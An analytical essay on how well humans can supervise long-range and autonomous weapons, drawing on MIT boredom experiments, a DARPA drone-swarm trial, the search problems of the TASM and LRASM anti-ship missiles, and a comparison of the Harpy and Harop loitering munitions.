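Long missions often give operators too little work. Predator shifts can last up to 12 hours, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, and crews spend most of that time watching and waiting. To study the effect of low workload, a team at MIT ran a four-hour experiment in which almost nothing happened. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes the experiment in detail, and the journal article *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) reports the findings.

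Each of the 30 participants supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became detectable each hour. The software prompted participants to review its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They sat three to a room with snacks, magazines, phones and internet access, and video cameras recorded what they did.

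The required tasks took up 1.87 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants made extra work for themselves by adding searches and revising plans, which brought the total to 11.4 per cent. They were still distracted for 44 per cent of the time, mostly by reading, email, homework and their phones. They gave the mission their full attention for 34 per cent of the time and divided their attention for the remaining 22 per cent. Full attention declined over the first three hours, and Hart found no significant difference between the third and fourth.

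Some participants did well despite being distracted. The second-best scored only 1 per cent below the best, although Cummings and colleagues report that he was distracted for almost a third of the experiment, and a later paper from the same laboratory puts the figure at about 45 per cent. He looked back at the screen often enough to help when the automation needed input. Across the whole group, participants who paid more attention tended to score better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was fairly weak and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

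The task probably made switching easier. A button blinked when a new plan was ready, and messages appeared in a chat box, so someone who looked up every few minutes could catch most of what mattered. A bus that reaches a bridge two minutes before a strike gives no such signal, and an operator who checks every few minutes could miss it. Periodic checks therefore suit the flight out better than the last few minutes before an attack.

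Participants who interacted more with the simulation found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles did slightly worse at tracking targets, a task the software handled mostly by itself. Hart's explanation is that each intervention interrupted the automatic scheduling. Regular video gamers were worse at destroying hostile targets, perhaps because they were used to more excitement. Both findings come from one small experiment, but they are a reason to be careful about giving operators extra tasks just to keep them awake.

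### One commander and about a hundred robots

The largest trials were part of OFFSET, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) that tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*. Their evidence comes from the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where one commander at a time directed the swarm. On the main test days, it had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones.

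The commander wore a virtual reality headset in a building at the site and saw the robots as symbols on a model of the town. She gave orders such as "surveil this building" instead of steering the robots herself. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and sent replacements when batteries ran low. Coded tags on walls and boxes represented civilians, hostile fighters and explosives, and the robots' cameras could read them easily.

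One person can exceed the limits found in the other experiments by giving orders to groups. If one order occupies 20 robots for ten minutes, the commander needs to give each robot only a few seconds of attention, but she knows much less about each one. This arrangement suits a search of a town but would be a poor way to check 20 separate targets before an attack.

Adams and colleagues measured the commander's workload. Sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a computer model turned the readings into a workload estimate every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, passed the threshold for overload. Overload was more common in some busy periods. On the day visitors came to watch, the team tried to launch everything at once and used 74 different vehicles in 35 minutes. The model recorded overload 70 times in that period, or in about one estimate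 in six.

The workload figures have weaknesses. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from an older model, although one of the commanders rated visual workload as the largest part of the job. The noise meter often failed, and the researchers filled the gaps with simulated readings. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks of training might have found the job much harder.

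The trial shows that a well-prepared expert can keep a large swarm working and avoid overload most of the time. The researchers did not measure situational awareness, so nobody knows how often the commander overlooked a robot doing the wrong thing or whether she could have stopped it in time. Other team members also helped her by watching the robots for safety and changing their batteries. Murphy and Burke's rule of thumb of at least one person per vehicle looks far too cautious for moving robots around a town, but the trial does not settle how many people are needed to supervise the robots' use of force.

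The conditions were also nearly the opposite of those on a long-range mission. The drones flew for 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, and the system was designed for a commander close to the battle with a fast, reliable link. Individual robots lost contact when buildings blocked the signal, but they were a short distance away in a fenced training area.

### Alerts, summaries, shifts and smaller workloads

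An obvious remedy for boredom is an alarm that prompts operators to look at the screen. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested one on nine MIT students. Each student did two four-hour sessions like those in the boredom experiment, one with chimes and one without. The chimes became more and less frequent in a regular cycle, to encourage the kind of switching that the second-best participant had used.

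The chimes made no significant difference to scores or attention. These students were unusually attentive, distracted only 12 per cent of the time, and some were confused when a chime prompted them to look at a screen they were already watching. The most distracted student seemed to follow the rhythm of the chimes, but his results are very weak evidence for alerts. He scored above the group average with the chimes and below it without them, but his own score was lower in the session with chimes, which was also his first.

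The chimes sounded on a timetable, regardless of events. An alarm that sounds when a vehicle enters the target area would be more useful, as long as the software can recognise the vehicle and the link can carry the warning. Operators would learn to ignore the alarm if it sounded falsely too often.

Another remedy is to summarise what changed while the operator was away. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations*, Wan, Scott and Cummings (2007) worked on ways to help people return to a task they had to leave. They note that interruptions make people slower and more prone to error, and disrupt team coordination. If an operator has been on the telephone for ten minutes, her computer has a record of everything she missed and can show her the important parts.

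After a communications gap, the ground computer has no record of what happened during it. Once the drone regains contact, it can send a summary of its own flight, including its fuel, position and any faults. But it was flying elsewhere during the gap, so its cameras did not record what happened at the target. Only a satellite, another drone or a person nearby could supply that information. A summary that details the drone's condition but omits the target could make the operator overconfident.

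Shorter shifts may help, but the boredom experiment suggests they would have to be much shorter. Attention had already dropped by the second hour, so cutting a shift from 12 hours to eight might achieve little. However, everyone in the experiment worked for four hours, so it did not compare shift lengths directly. On the 5.6-hour flight in the earlier example, two-hour shifts would mean two handovers, and each new operator would be fresh but would not have watched the earlier part of the mission. It would make sense to put the last handover well before the attack, so that the new operator has time to catch up.

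Reducing the number of vehicles per operator has the best experimental support. Navy personnel did worse with 16 missiles than with fewer, and Nelson's operators did worse with five drones than with three. Fewer vehicles would shorten the queues, but would not prevent lapses of attention or misunderstandings. In the boredom experiment, people had only four vehicles each and were distracted for almost half the time. The Uruzgan crew had one aircraft, watched closely for hours and still misunderstood what they saw.

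A planner could also stagger the drones' arrivals. One operator cannot check ten targets if ten drones reach them in the same minute, but she has about five minutes for each if the drones arrive five minutes apart. But the first explosion warns the defenders at the other nine targets, and the later drones spend longer within range of their guns. A force that wants simultaneous strikes would need more operators when the drones reach their targets, even if one person can watch all ten on the way.

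Another option is to give the operator a real part in the decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested whether intermediate levels of automation, where person and computer share the work, keep people involved. The earlier navigation experiment supports the idea. For a weapon, it would favour requiring the operator's consent before an attack over letting her veto it. If she has lost track of events, a system that needs her consent waits, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead. However, requiring consent only works if the link is up at that moment, and a tired operator may approve requests without checking them properly.

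### From the simulator to combat

The results of these experiments could be too pessimistic. Many of the participants were students playing for gift cards, and trained crews would know their equipment better and take the task more seriously. The boredom experiment also allowed people to read and browse the internet, which a military commander could forbid. Cummings and Mitchell compressed several hours of work into 30 minutes, so problems came faster than they would on a real strike.

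Other features of the experiments made the work easier than combat. In the boredom experiment, participants used a colour code to label targets as hostile or friendly, and in the swarm trial the robots read printed tags. Deciding whether a person is a fighter is often the hardest part of the job, as it was in Uruzgan, and both experiments largely removed it. Real enemies hide among civilians, use decoys and jam communications. Missions also last much longer than the experiments did. Lawrence Spinetta, a former Predator squadron commander, told MIT News that crews may watch one location for weeks or months.

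The exact limits are therefore unlikely to hold in wartime. Performance in a simulator fell at 16 missiles, but a navy should not conclude from this that its controllers can handle 12 in combat. The general pattern of overload and boredom is more reliable, because overload appeared among Navy personnel and air traffic controllers as well as students, and crews of real drones report the same boredom as the students.

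The experiments are least informative about long gaps in contact. Participants in the MIT simulations could look at an up-to-date display whenever they chose, so an operator who had lost track of a drone could recover by paying attention. After four hours without a link, an operator first has to get a new picture of the target, then work out how it differs from the old one, and she may have only the last few minutes of the flight to do both.

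## Long-range anti-ship missiles: Tomahawk and LRASM

In the 1970s, the designers of long-range anti-ship missiles faced the problem of long gaps in contact and left the final search to the missile. According to the retired naval officer Holland, in *Outlaw Shark*, a large warship's own sensors reach about 30 nautical miles and a submarine's about 10. (A nautical mile is 1.852 km.) A crew that wanted to hit a ship 250 nautical miles away needed somebody else to report its position, and the ship would have moved by the time the missile arrived.

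The US Navy's first missile for such distances was the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, or TASM. It entered service on surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the Tomahawk. Once a crew had fired the missile, they could not update it or call it back.

### The area of uncertainty

The area of uncertainty is the area where a moving target may be when the weapon arrives. A missile flying at 480 knots takes about 31 minutes to reach a target 250 nautical miles away. In that time, a ship that can sail at 30 knots could move about 16 nautical miles in any direction.

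flight time = 250 ÷ 480 ≈ 0.52 hours, or about 31 minutes

distance the ship can move = 250 × 30 ÷ 480 ≈ 15.6 nautical miles

area = π × 15.6² ≈ 770 square nautical miles

That is slightly more than the area of Luxembourg. The range comes from *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, a 1981 report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. CSIS gives almost the same figure, 460 km. The speed is near the top of the 375 to 560 mph band in the U.S. Naval Institute history. At 375 mph, the flight would take 46 minutes and the area would more than double, to about 1,660 square nautical miles.

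The area of uncertainty grows with the square of the flight time, so extra range enlarges it quickly. The Navy's older Harpoon missile had a range of about 60 nautical miles. At 480 knots it would arrive in seven and a half minutes, with an area of uncertainty of 44 square nautical miles. Holland explains that the Harpoon relied on this short flight. It flew to the reported position, switched on its seeker and usually had little searching to do. TASM flew about four times as far, and its area of uncertainty was about 17 times as large.

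The calculation so far assumes that the crew knew exactly where the ship was at launch. In practice, the report was already old and somewhat inaccurate. A fuller formula for the radius is

r = e + v(a + t)

where e is the error in the reported position, v is the ship's top speed, a is the age of the report at launch and t is the flight time. Commander Cuccias used the same reasoning in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985), adding the ship's possible movement to the original error to get the circle that a search would have to cover.

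The table leaves out the position error and shows the effect of age alone. The last column assumes one neutral ship per 1,000 square nautical miles, an invented figure.

| Age of the report at launch | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships expected inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 15.6 | 770 | 0.8 |
| 6 minutes | 18.6 | 1,090 | 1.1 |
| 30 minutes | 30.6 | 2,950 | 2.9 |
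| 60 minutes | 45.6 | 6,540 | 6.5 |

In Outlaw Shark, a Navy experiment in which a headquarters in Naples relayed intelligence to a submarine, the delay was about six minutes at best. The working system was slower. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2*, a blog article based mostly on a book by the naval historian Norman Friedman, says the delay fell from several hours in the early 1970s to usually less than an hour.

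These circles are worst cases, since they allow for a ship that turns in any direction and sails at full speed. A crew that does not know it is a target will probably hold its course, and the Navy's computers projected each ship's track forward on that assumption. The projection was least reliable for a warship that suspected an attack.

### How TASM searched

Rear Admiral Walter Locke, who ran the cruise missile project, modelled the missile's search on that of the scout bombers at the Battle of Midway in 1942. The missile flew towards the target's estimated position. If its seeker had found nothing by the time it got there, it began a radar search pattern over the area where the ship might be. It also carried a receiver that detected radar signals typical of the chosen ship, which helped distinguish it from other vessels, but only if the target had its radar on.

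In a test in December 1976, a missile flew 175 nautical miles towards its target and another 173 in a search pattern before it found the ship, 240 nautical miles from the launch point. Holland calls this the first long-range flight by an anti-ship cruise missile with no link to a controller. At 480 knots, the search alone would have taken nearly 22 minutes, long enough for a 30-knot ship to move another 11 nautical miles. Searching also used fuel, and Naval Gazing says that although the missile could fly about 450 nautical miles, the need to search cut its effective range to about 250.

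The missile's altitude also involved a trade-off. CSIS says it could skim the sea or fly as high as 450 m. By the horizon formula given earlier, a seeker 15 m above the water can detect the top of a 20 m ship from at most 34 km, while one at 450 m can detect it from about 106 km. Flying higher would shorten the search, but the ship's radar could then detect the missile from the same distance.

### The risk to other ships

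Cuccias opened his 1985 article with a near miss from the Second World War. The US Coast Guard cutter *Northland* was looking for survivors of torpedoed convoy ships when it strayed within six miles of the battle between the Royal Navy and the German battleship *Bismarck*. British gunners took it for one of the *Bismarck*'s escorts and trained their guns on it. They could see the cutter and identified it at the last moment, but a crew firing a Tomahawk over the horizon would have no chance to check its target by sight.

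He thought some of the answers he had heard to this worry were evasive, including that "other shipping shouldn't be there". GAO had already found in 1981 that the Navy had a seriously limited ability to find ships over the horizon, and especially to identify them. The Navy also ran its tests in a structured environment without specific criteria for success, so a good result would not have shown how the system would perform in a crowded sea.

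In a 1980s simulation described by Naval Gazing, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, eight hit neutral ships and the remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy's goal was for 90 per cent to hit the intended target, but only 12 per cent did. Naval Gazing points out that half the missiles hit an enemy vessel of some kind, which is a respectable result in an all-out naval war. In a smaller conflict, the hits on neutral ships would matter more. They made up about one in ten of all hits, though that proportion would depend heavily on how much neutral traffic the simulation included, which Naval Gazing does not give.

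The Soviet Navy handled the problem by keeping people involved, using aircraft to spot targets and pass updates to missiles in flight. American submarines could not easily copy this, because their doctrine put stealth first and transmissions can reveal a submarine's position.

Cuccias proposed something similar for surface ships. A radar drone would search the area while a jet's crew, out of range of the enemy's missiles, analysed its data. The drone would then descend and inspect the most likely ships with a camera before anyone fired. The jet or a fast ship would guide the Tomahawk in flight. For a target 1,000 miles away, the drone would fly for almost nine hours. He conceded that his method would not work in a severe storm or with 100 targets in the search area.

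### Why the Navy withdrew it

The Navy removed TASM from its warships in 1994 and later converted the missiles for attacks on land. It had never fired one in combat. The U.S. Naval Institute history attributes the removal to the difficulty of identifying ships several hundred miles away and to the missile's subsonic speed, which gave a fast ship time to escape. Naval Gazing links the decision to the end of the Cold War, which removed the Soviet surface fleet that TASM was meant to sink.

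Both explanations are probably right, but the timing better supports the second. The Navy knew about the identification problem before TASM entered service and kept the missile for more than a decade. GAO had also questioned whether the threat justified a missile that cost about $4.4 million, five times as much as a Harpoon. After the Soviet collapse, the Navy was more likely to fight near busy coasts, where the risk to merchant ships was higher and few enemy fleets justified taking it.

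### Redirecting a Tomahawk by satellite

The Tactical Tomahawk, also called Block IV, is a later land-attack version with a two-way satellite link. Controllers can monitor its condition, give it a new target in flight or have it circle while they wait for one. It can also send back a snapshot from its camera.

The link greatly reduces the area of uncertainty, because the area depends on the time since the last update, not the whole flight time. If the missile receives its last update two minutes before it arrives, a 30-knot ship can move only one nautical mile in that time. The area is then about 3 square nautical miles instead of 770, provided that the ship's position in the update was current when the missile received it.

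C4ISRNET (2015) reported a test in which the destroyer USS *Kidd* fired a Tomahawk on a planned route. A surveillance aircraft sent the position of a moving target ship to a control centre in California. The centre passed new data to the missile, which hit the ship.

Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk’s Chops* notes that the missile could not find a moving target by itself, and that updates depend on an aircraft or ship that can survive the enemy's defences long enough to supply them. If the enemy shoots down the observer, controllers may have nothing useful to send, even if the satellite link works perfectly. Circling gives controllers more time, but a missile waiting over empty sea collects no information about a ship 50 miles away. Controllers can also have too much to attend to, as the Navy personnel did when they had to redirect 16 simulated missiles.

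The Navy has since returned to the idea of an anti-ship Tomahawk. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes a new version called the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which builds on a modernised missile with upgraded communications.

### LRASM and the loss of the link

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) is the Navy's missile for use against an enemy who can cut the link or drive away the observer. Lockheed Martin developed it from an existing land-attack missile. NAVAIR, the command that develops and buys the Navy's aircraft and their weapons, says in *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)* that the missile depends less on surveillance aircraft, network links and GPS, and can find a specific target from less precise information.

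LRASM navigates to the target area by GPS and inertial sensors, which track the missile's movement. According to TWZ, a passive infrared seeker then looks for ships, and the missile compares them with a stored database of threats. Unlike TASM's radar, an infrared seeker transmits nothing, so it does not warn the target. The missile is meant to pick out the important ship in a group, and it can accept updates in flight if its data link is working.

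In early LRASM tests, control passed from people to the missile during flight. In 2013 a B-1 bomber released an LRASM off California. According to DARPA, the missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, then switched to autonomous guidance and hit a 260-foot unmanned ship. In a second test, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, the bomber sent updates by data link before the missile took over, found the target and verified it. Test ranges keep merchant ships away for safety, so these successes are weak evidence of how the missile would perform in busy waters.

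The Navy's official description calls LRASM's guidance algorithms "semi-autonomous", the Pentagon's term for weapons that attack only what an operator has selected. *A True Autonomous Hunter-Killer Missile* (2013), from the commentary site StrategyPage, makes the opposite claim in its title. It offers no legal analysis, but it describes the missile searching for signs of one of three target ships in the 2013 test. The account leaves unclear whether the operators had picked that ship or left the missile to choose among the three.

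The second case can still count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's policy allows an operator to select a specific group, and Just Security notes that its examples include "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels". The policy does not state how closely such a group must stay together. A flotilla of three ships watched by a patrol aircraft is clearly a specific group. If the ships separate and mix with other traffic, it becomes as doubtful that the operator has selected a specific group as it was with the scattered tanks in Just Security's example.

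In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), the former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work classes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM) as an autonomous "bounded search" weapon, meaning one that hunts for targets inside a set area. Yet its crews also fired it at an enemy ship that somebody had detected. This puts TASM close to the line Work draws between weapons whose target a person chooses before activating them and weapons that choose a target afterwards.

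By that test, the right label for LRASM may depend on the mission. Suppose an operator picks one ship in a flotilla and the link fails ten minutes before impact. The ship can move 5 nautical miles in that time, so the missile has to search about 79 square nautical miles for a known ship, and "semi-autonomous" fits well. If she instead sends the same missile, with the same software, after an hour-old report of "a destroyer of this class", it may attack the first ship that matches, which is close to what TASM did.

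A stored database should protect most merchant ships, because this kind of weapon does not attack a vessel unless it matches an entry. It offers less protection to neutral warships. Russia and China, for instance, have both operated *Sovremenny*-class destroyers, and a heat image alone may not reveal which navy a ship belongs to. Better sensors reduce mistakes about a ship's type, but they cannot always establish its nationality or whether its crew is trying to surrender.

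LRASM is in service and is being fitted to more aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) reports that the Navy fielded version 1.1 in 2023 and was still running operational tests on it. Hindustan Times' *US B-2 bombers equipped with LRASM* reports that the F/A-18E/F fighter and the B-1 bomber are cleared to carry it, and that a B-2 fired one at a decommissioned ship during a 2026 exercise. The Navy announced work to fit it to the B-52 in October 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *U.S. Navy Plans Ship-Killing Missiles For B-52 Fleet*. Δημητράτος's *Τον 500ό αντιπλοϊκό πύραυλο μεγάλης εμβέλειας παρέλαβε το πολεμικό ναυτικό των ΗΠΑ* (2026) reports that the Navy had received its 500th LRASM by December.

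The next version of LRASM, the C-3, would make TASM's old problem worse unless its communications keep working. The Navy scheduled an early operational capability for the summer of 2026. Lockheed Martin gives LRASM's range only as more than 200 nautical miles, but Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range* (2025) puts the C-3's at about 1,000 miles. At 480 knots, the missile would take about 1.8 hours to fly that far. In that time, a 30-knot ship could move 54 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 9,300 square nautical miles, 12 times the figure for TASM. At that range, the C-3 will need to exchange information with military satellites, which the same article says it can do.

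### Have cruise missiles always done this?

The history of the land-attack Tomahawk supports the view that long unsupervised flight is not new. In the 1991 Gulf War, US ships and submarines fired nearly 300 Tomahawks at Iraq. Each steered itself by comparing the ground below with stored terrain maps, then compared the target area with a stored picture. A flight to the missile's full range of about 1,000 miles takes roughly two hours, and nobody could watch those early missiles or call them back. In 1998, *Time* magazine listed "purring off to its targets by itself" among the Tomahawk's advantages.

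The argument is right that the lack of a human observer does not by itself make a weapon unacceptable. If it did, artillery shells and every Tomahawk fired in 1991 would also be unacceptable.

But a planner picked the particular building that an early land-attack Tomahawk would hit, and the stored picture helped the missile find it. GAO's *Cruise Missiles* measures success in the Gulf War by whether missiles hit their "intended aim points", which is only possible because people chose those points before launch. A land-attack missile that worked perfectly hit the target the planner had examined, whereas TASM could work perfectly and sink a ship that matched its instructions but that nobody had examined.

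Even when a target is fixed, its use and the people inside can change. In February 1991, US aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad, which planners had taken for a military command post, and killed hundreds of civilians sheltering there. The aircraft had crews and the bombs hit the intended building, but neither made up for the planners' outdated information.

For a cruise missile, that picture ages during planning as well as during the flight. If the planner uses a three-day-old photograph and the missile flies for two hours, her knowledge is more than three days old at impact. She can reduce the risk to people in a building by studying when they use it and striking when it is usually empty. Controllers can also divert a Tactical Tomahawk in flight if somebody near the target reports a change soon enough. Neither measure helps if the original judgement about the target was wrong.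 In August 1998, Tomahawks hit a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan where US intelligence officials believed Osama bin Laden was making chemical weapons. Many people have since disputed that belief, and live video of the roof would not have shown whether it was true.

The Pentagon has treated a weapon's search for targets as more dangerous than the distance it flies. After the Gulf War, it developed LOCAAS, a small weapon that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. Tests were successful, but Work says defence leaders never fielded it, because they feared unintended attacks, especially if the search grew longer or wider. A data link could have let a person check the targets, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. The Pentagon had for years sent Tomahawks more than ten times as far with nobody watching. It had also accepted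 TASM's search area, which was about 16 times as large as LOCAAS's, but TASM searched open sea, where a warship is easier to tell from its surroundings than a missile launcher is from a lorry.

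## Loitering munitions: Harpy and Harop

The Pentagon shelved LOCAAS because it feared what a weapon searching over land might hit, but Israel had already built and exported such a weapon, the Harpy. Made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), the Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use armed drone that can wait or search over an area before it strikes. It detects radar signals and dives on a radar that matches its programmed criteria, without an operator approving the strike. IAI's later Harop sends video to an operator, who chooses the target and can call off the attack.

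Harpy and Harop use similar launch canisters and ground control stations and have the same published range and endurance. Comparing them therefore shows fairly well what difference an operator makes, although their sensors also differ.

### Range, endurance and control distance

Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (April 2023) lists a range of 200 km and an endurance of nine hours for both the Harpy and the Harop, citing IAI's product pages as accessible on 5 January 2023. It gives no separate control distance for either weapon and does not specify whether 200 km is how far the weapon can fly or how far away an operator can control it.

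The 200 km figure is probably the distance from the launcher to the search area, though for the Harop it could be the reach of its data link. The reach of a radio link would not limit the Harpy, which needs no operator during its flight. The figure cannot be the total distance flown, because a drone that covered 200 km in nine hours would average 22 km/h, far too slow for a winged aircraft of this size to stay in the air.

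Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which a defence website calls a near-copy of the Harpy, has a reported range of 1,000 km and an endurance of five hours, according to figures from November 2022. At 200 km/h, it would fly 1,000 km in that time, so its "range" may well be the total distance flown. The two manufacturers may therefore be measuring different things, and a range figure five times the Harpy's may not mean that the Chien Hsiang can reach targets five times as far away.

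### From launch to strike

The table follows each weapon through a normal mission, based on the descriptions that Watts and Bode collected.

| Stage | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Planners set the search area and the radar frequencies to look for | Planners set a holding area |
| Flight out | The autopilot flies to the search area | The autopilot flies to the holding area, and the operator can monitor it |
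| Search | The seeker compares the signals it receives with the stored frequencies | The operator directs the drone to the target area and watches the video |
| Decision to attack | A matching signal starts the attack | The operator selects a target and authorises the attack |
| Dive | The weapon breaks off if the radar stops transmitting | The operator can break off the attack |
| Last human intervention | Launch, in a version without a data link | During the dive, as long as the link works |

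IAI has also developed a data link for the Harpy that lets an operator designate targets remotely, so operators of some versions may be able to intervene later in the flight. Without the link, the Harpy can fly unsupervised for the whole nine hours.

If the enemy crew switches off the radar that a Harpy is attacking, the weapon abandons its dive and goes back to circling. The crew that launched it cannot stop the attack, even if a school bus pulls up beside the radar. IAI advertises the Harpy's response to a radar shutdown as aborting an attack, and a buyer could easily mistake it for an operator's abort command.

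An abort command has to reach the Harop during its dive, which can take the drone below the horizon of a distant control station. The formula given earlier shows when this happens. Suppose the station has an antenna 10 m high and no relay, and the drone descends at 80 m per second, an invented but plausible rate.

| Distance from the station | Height at which direct contact ends | Time left before impact |
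|---|---|---|
| 50 km | about 80 m | 1 second |
| 100 km | about 450 m | 6 seconds |
| 150 km | about 1,100 m | 14 seconds |
| 200 km | about 2,060 m | 26 seconds |

At 50 km, the operator can watch almost until impact, but at 200 km she loses the picture 26 seconds before impact and cannot see anyone who walks up to the target after that. A drone approaching at an altitude of 1,500 m would have no direct contact with the operator at 200 km. A relay aircraft would largely remove the problem. The same geometry applies to the Mini Harpy, a smaller weapon for which IAI promises "control up to the last moment".

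An operator guiding a dive is already looking at the target, so she needs less time than someone supervising ten drones. She can intervene until a few seconds before impact if the link is available, but otherwise she has to make her final check before the drone loses contact.

Both weapons also need a way to end a mission in which they find nothing. Accounts commonly describe the original Harpy as destroying itself when it runs out of time. Planners can program the Harpy NG, an upgraded version that IAI showed in 2016, to attack a secondary target if it cannot find the first, or to ditch in a designated area.

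Ditching is safer for civilians if the area is empty, though it may leave an unexploded warhead behind. Attacking the secondary target is more worrying because it would happen at the end of a long search, when the planners' information about that target is oldest. Self-destruction limits how long the weapon can search and keeps the warhead away from anyone who might find it. But it is a poor substitute for an abort command, because the weapon can still hit the wrong target hours before it is due to destroy itself.

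### Why endurance matters apart from range

A weapon that stays close to its launcher can still encounter many objects if it flies long enough. A hypothetical drone that searches for military vehicles with a camera might fly at 100 km/h and see a strip of ground 2 km wide, called its swath.

area searched = speed × swath × time = 100 × 2 × hours

The munition searches 200 km² in one hour and 600 km² in three. It could cover all 600 km² within 20 km of its launcher by flying back and forth over neighbouring strips.

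Suppose there are 0.1 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, so the drone passes 20 in the first hour and 60 in three hours. If it has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each one, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among n vehicles is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 18 per cent after one hour, 45 per cent after three, and 84 per cent after nine hours and 180 vehicles. The figure rises because the drone has more chances to go wrong, even though its accuracy stays the same.

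The drone's first attack destroys it, so it can make only one such error, whereas the calculation is for a drone that can keep searching after a mistake. The single-use drone still has a 45 per cent chance of making that error within three hours. This is an average of 0.45 wrong attacks per search, compared with 0.6 for a reusable drone with the same error rate.

Finding the right target also ends the search. If the drone had a 50 per cent chance of finding a genuine target in each hour, the chance of a wrong attack within three hours would fall from 45 to about 21 per cent. A wrong attack is therefore most likely when the area contains no genuine target, for example because the enemy unit left before the drone arrived. Commanders are most likely to send the drone to an area like this when their intelligence is old.

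A tight boundary around the search area helps, but new vehicles can still enter. If the drone circled over the same 200 km² for three hours and new vehicles replaced half of those present each hour, it would encounter about 40 vehicles instead of 60. The chance of an error would be 33 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if the drone stopped after an hour. This is why proposals for legal limits usually cover time as well as area.

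Launching from closer range can make the search longer. A drone with nine hours of endurance and a speed of 100 km/h has seven hours left when it reaches a target area 200 km away, but eight and a half when the area is 50 km away. A planner who wanted to keep the search short would therefore have to set a time limit.

The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the calculation. Real errors often have a common cause, such as a stored image that resembles a popular make of lorry, or snow that hides the features the software relies on. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a flaw makes the software treat every vehicle as a target. The chance of a drone going wrong on a mission would then be only 1 per cent, however long it searched, but a drone with the flaw would attack the first vehicle it saw.

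That sounds much better than 45 per cent for a single drone, but less so when a force launches ten. The chance that all ten would attack the wrong vehicle in three hours would be about 1 in 2,800 if their errors were independent, but 1 in 100 if they all carried the same software. Correlated errors make a mission without mistakes more likely, but they also make it more likely that every drone in a salvo errs. Testing one drone many times in the same weather may not reveal a shared flaw.

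None of these percentages describes the Harpy, which ignores most vehicles because they give off no radar signal. Its risk of hitting the wrong target depends on how many transmitters in the area resemble the radar it is built to attack, and in most places these are far less common than lorries.

### The case for hunting radars without a link

Attacking air defences is dangerous for pilots because the radar they are looking for may be guiding missiles towards them. A drone can attack without putting a pilot at risk. Radar crews know that transmitting gives away their position, so they may switch on only briefly. Boaz Levy, an IAI executive whom Watts and Bode quote, says the company designed the Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. In the earlier bus example, the operator took 95 seconds to notice a change, understand it and decide. A radar that transmits for ten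 seconds would be off again long before she had decided.

A link is also least reliable where a radar-hunting weapon needs it, because an enemy is likely to protect its air defences with jammers. A Harpy that works without a link can carry on despite the jamming. It can be useful even if it never hits anything. If the radar crew knows that a Harpy is overhead and keeps the radar off, friendly aircraft can pass more safely, and the Harpy's endurance could keep the radar silent for up to nine hours.

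The argument about brief transmissions is weaker than it seems. The Harpy breaks off its dive when the signal stops, so a radar that transmits for only a few seconds may escape it. IAI's Mini Harpy combines a radar receiver with a camera and a data link. The receiver detects the signal and points the camera, and the operator can inspect the target and approve the attack. IAI says the weapon can also work autonomously, so the buyer decides whether an operator must approve attacks.

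A stronger argument is that a military radar is easier to recognise than most targets. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) call for a treaty on autonomous targeting and recommend that states limit such weapons to objects that are "military objectives by nature". Air-defence radars are among the clearest examples. If any autonomous weapon that searches over land is acceptable, one that hunts radars is easier to justify than one that looks for trucks.

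A radar signal contains no information about who is standing next to the transmitter. A crew can park a mobile radar beside a block of flats, and the Harpy will receive the same signal as it would from an empty field. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A commander who launches a Harpy has to do this in advance, for every place in the search area where a radar might appear in the next nine hours.

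The operator may be able to make that judgement reasonably well at sea or in a desert, but almost certainly not in a city. Bode and Watts recommend that states keep autonomous loitering munitions out of populated areas. The military disadvantage of that rule would depend on the country, since many of the most important air defences protect cities. The rule would also give an unscrupulous enemy a reason to move radars into towns, although attackers already face that problem with every other weapon.

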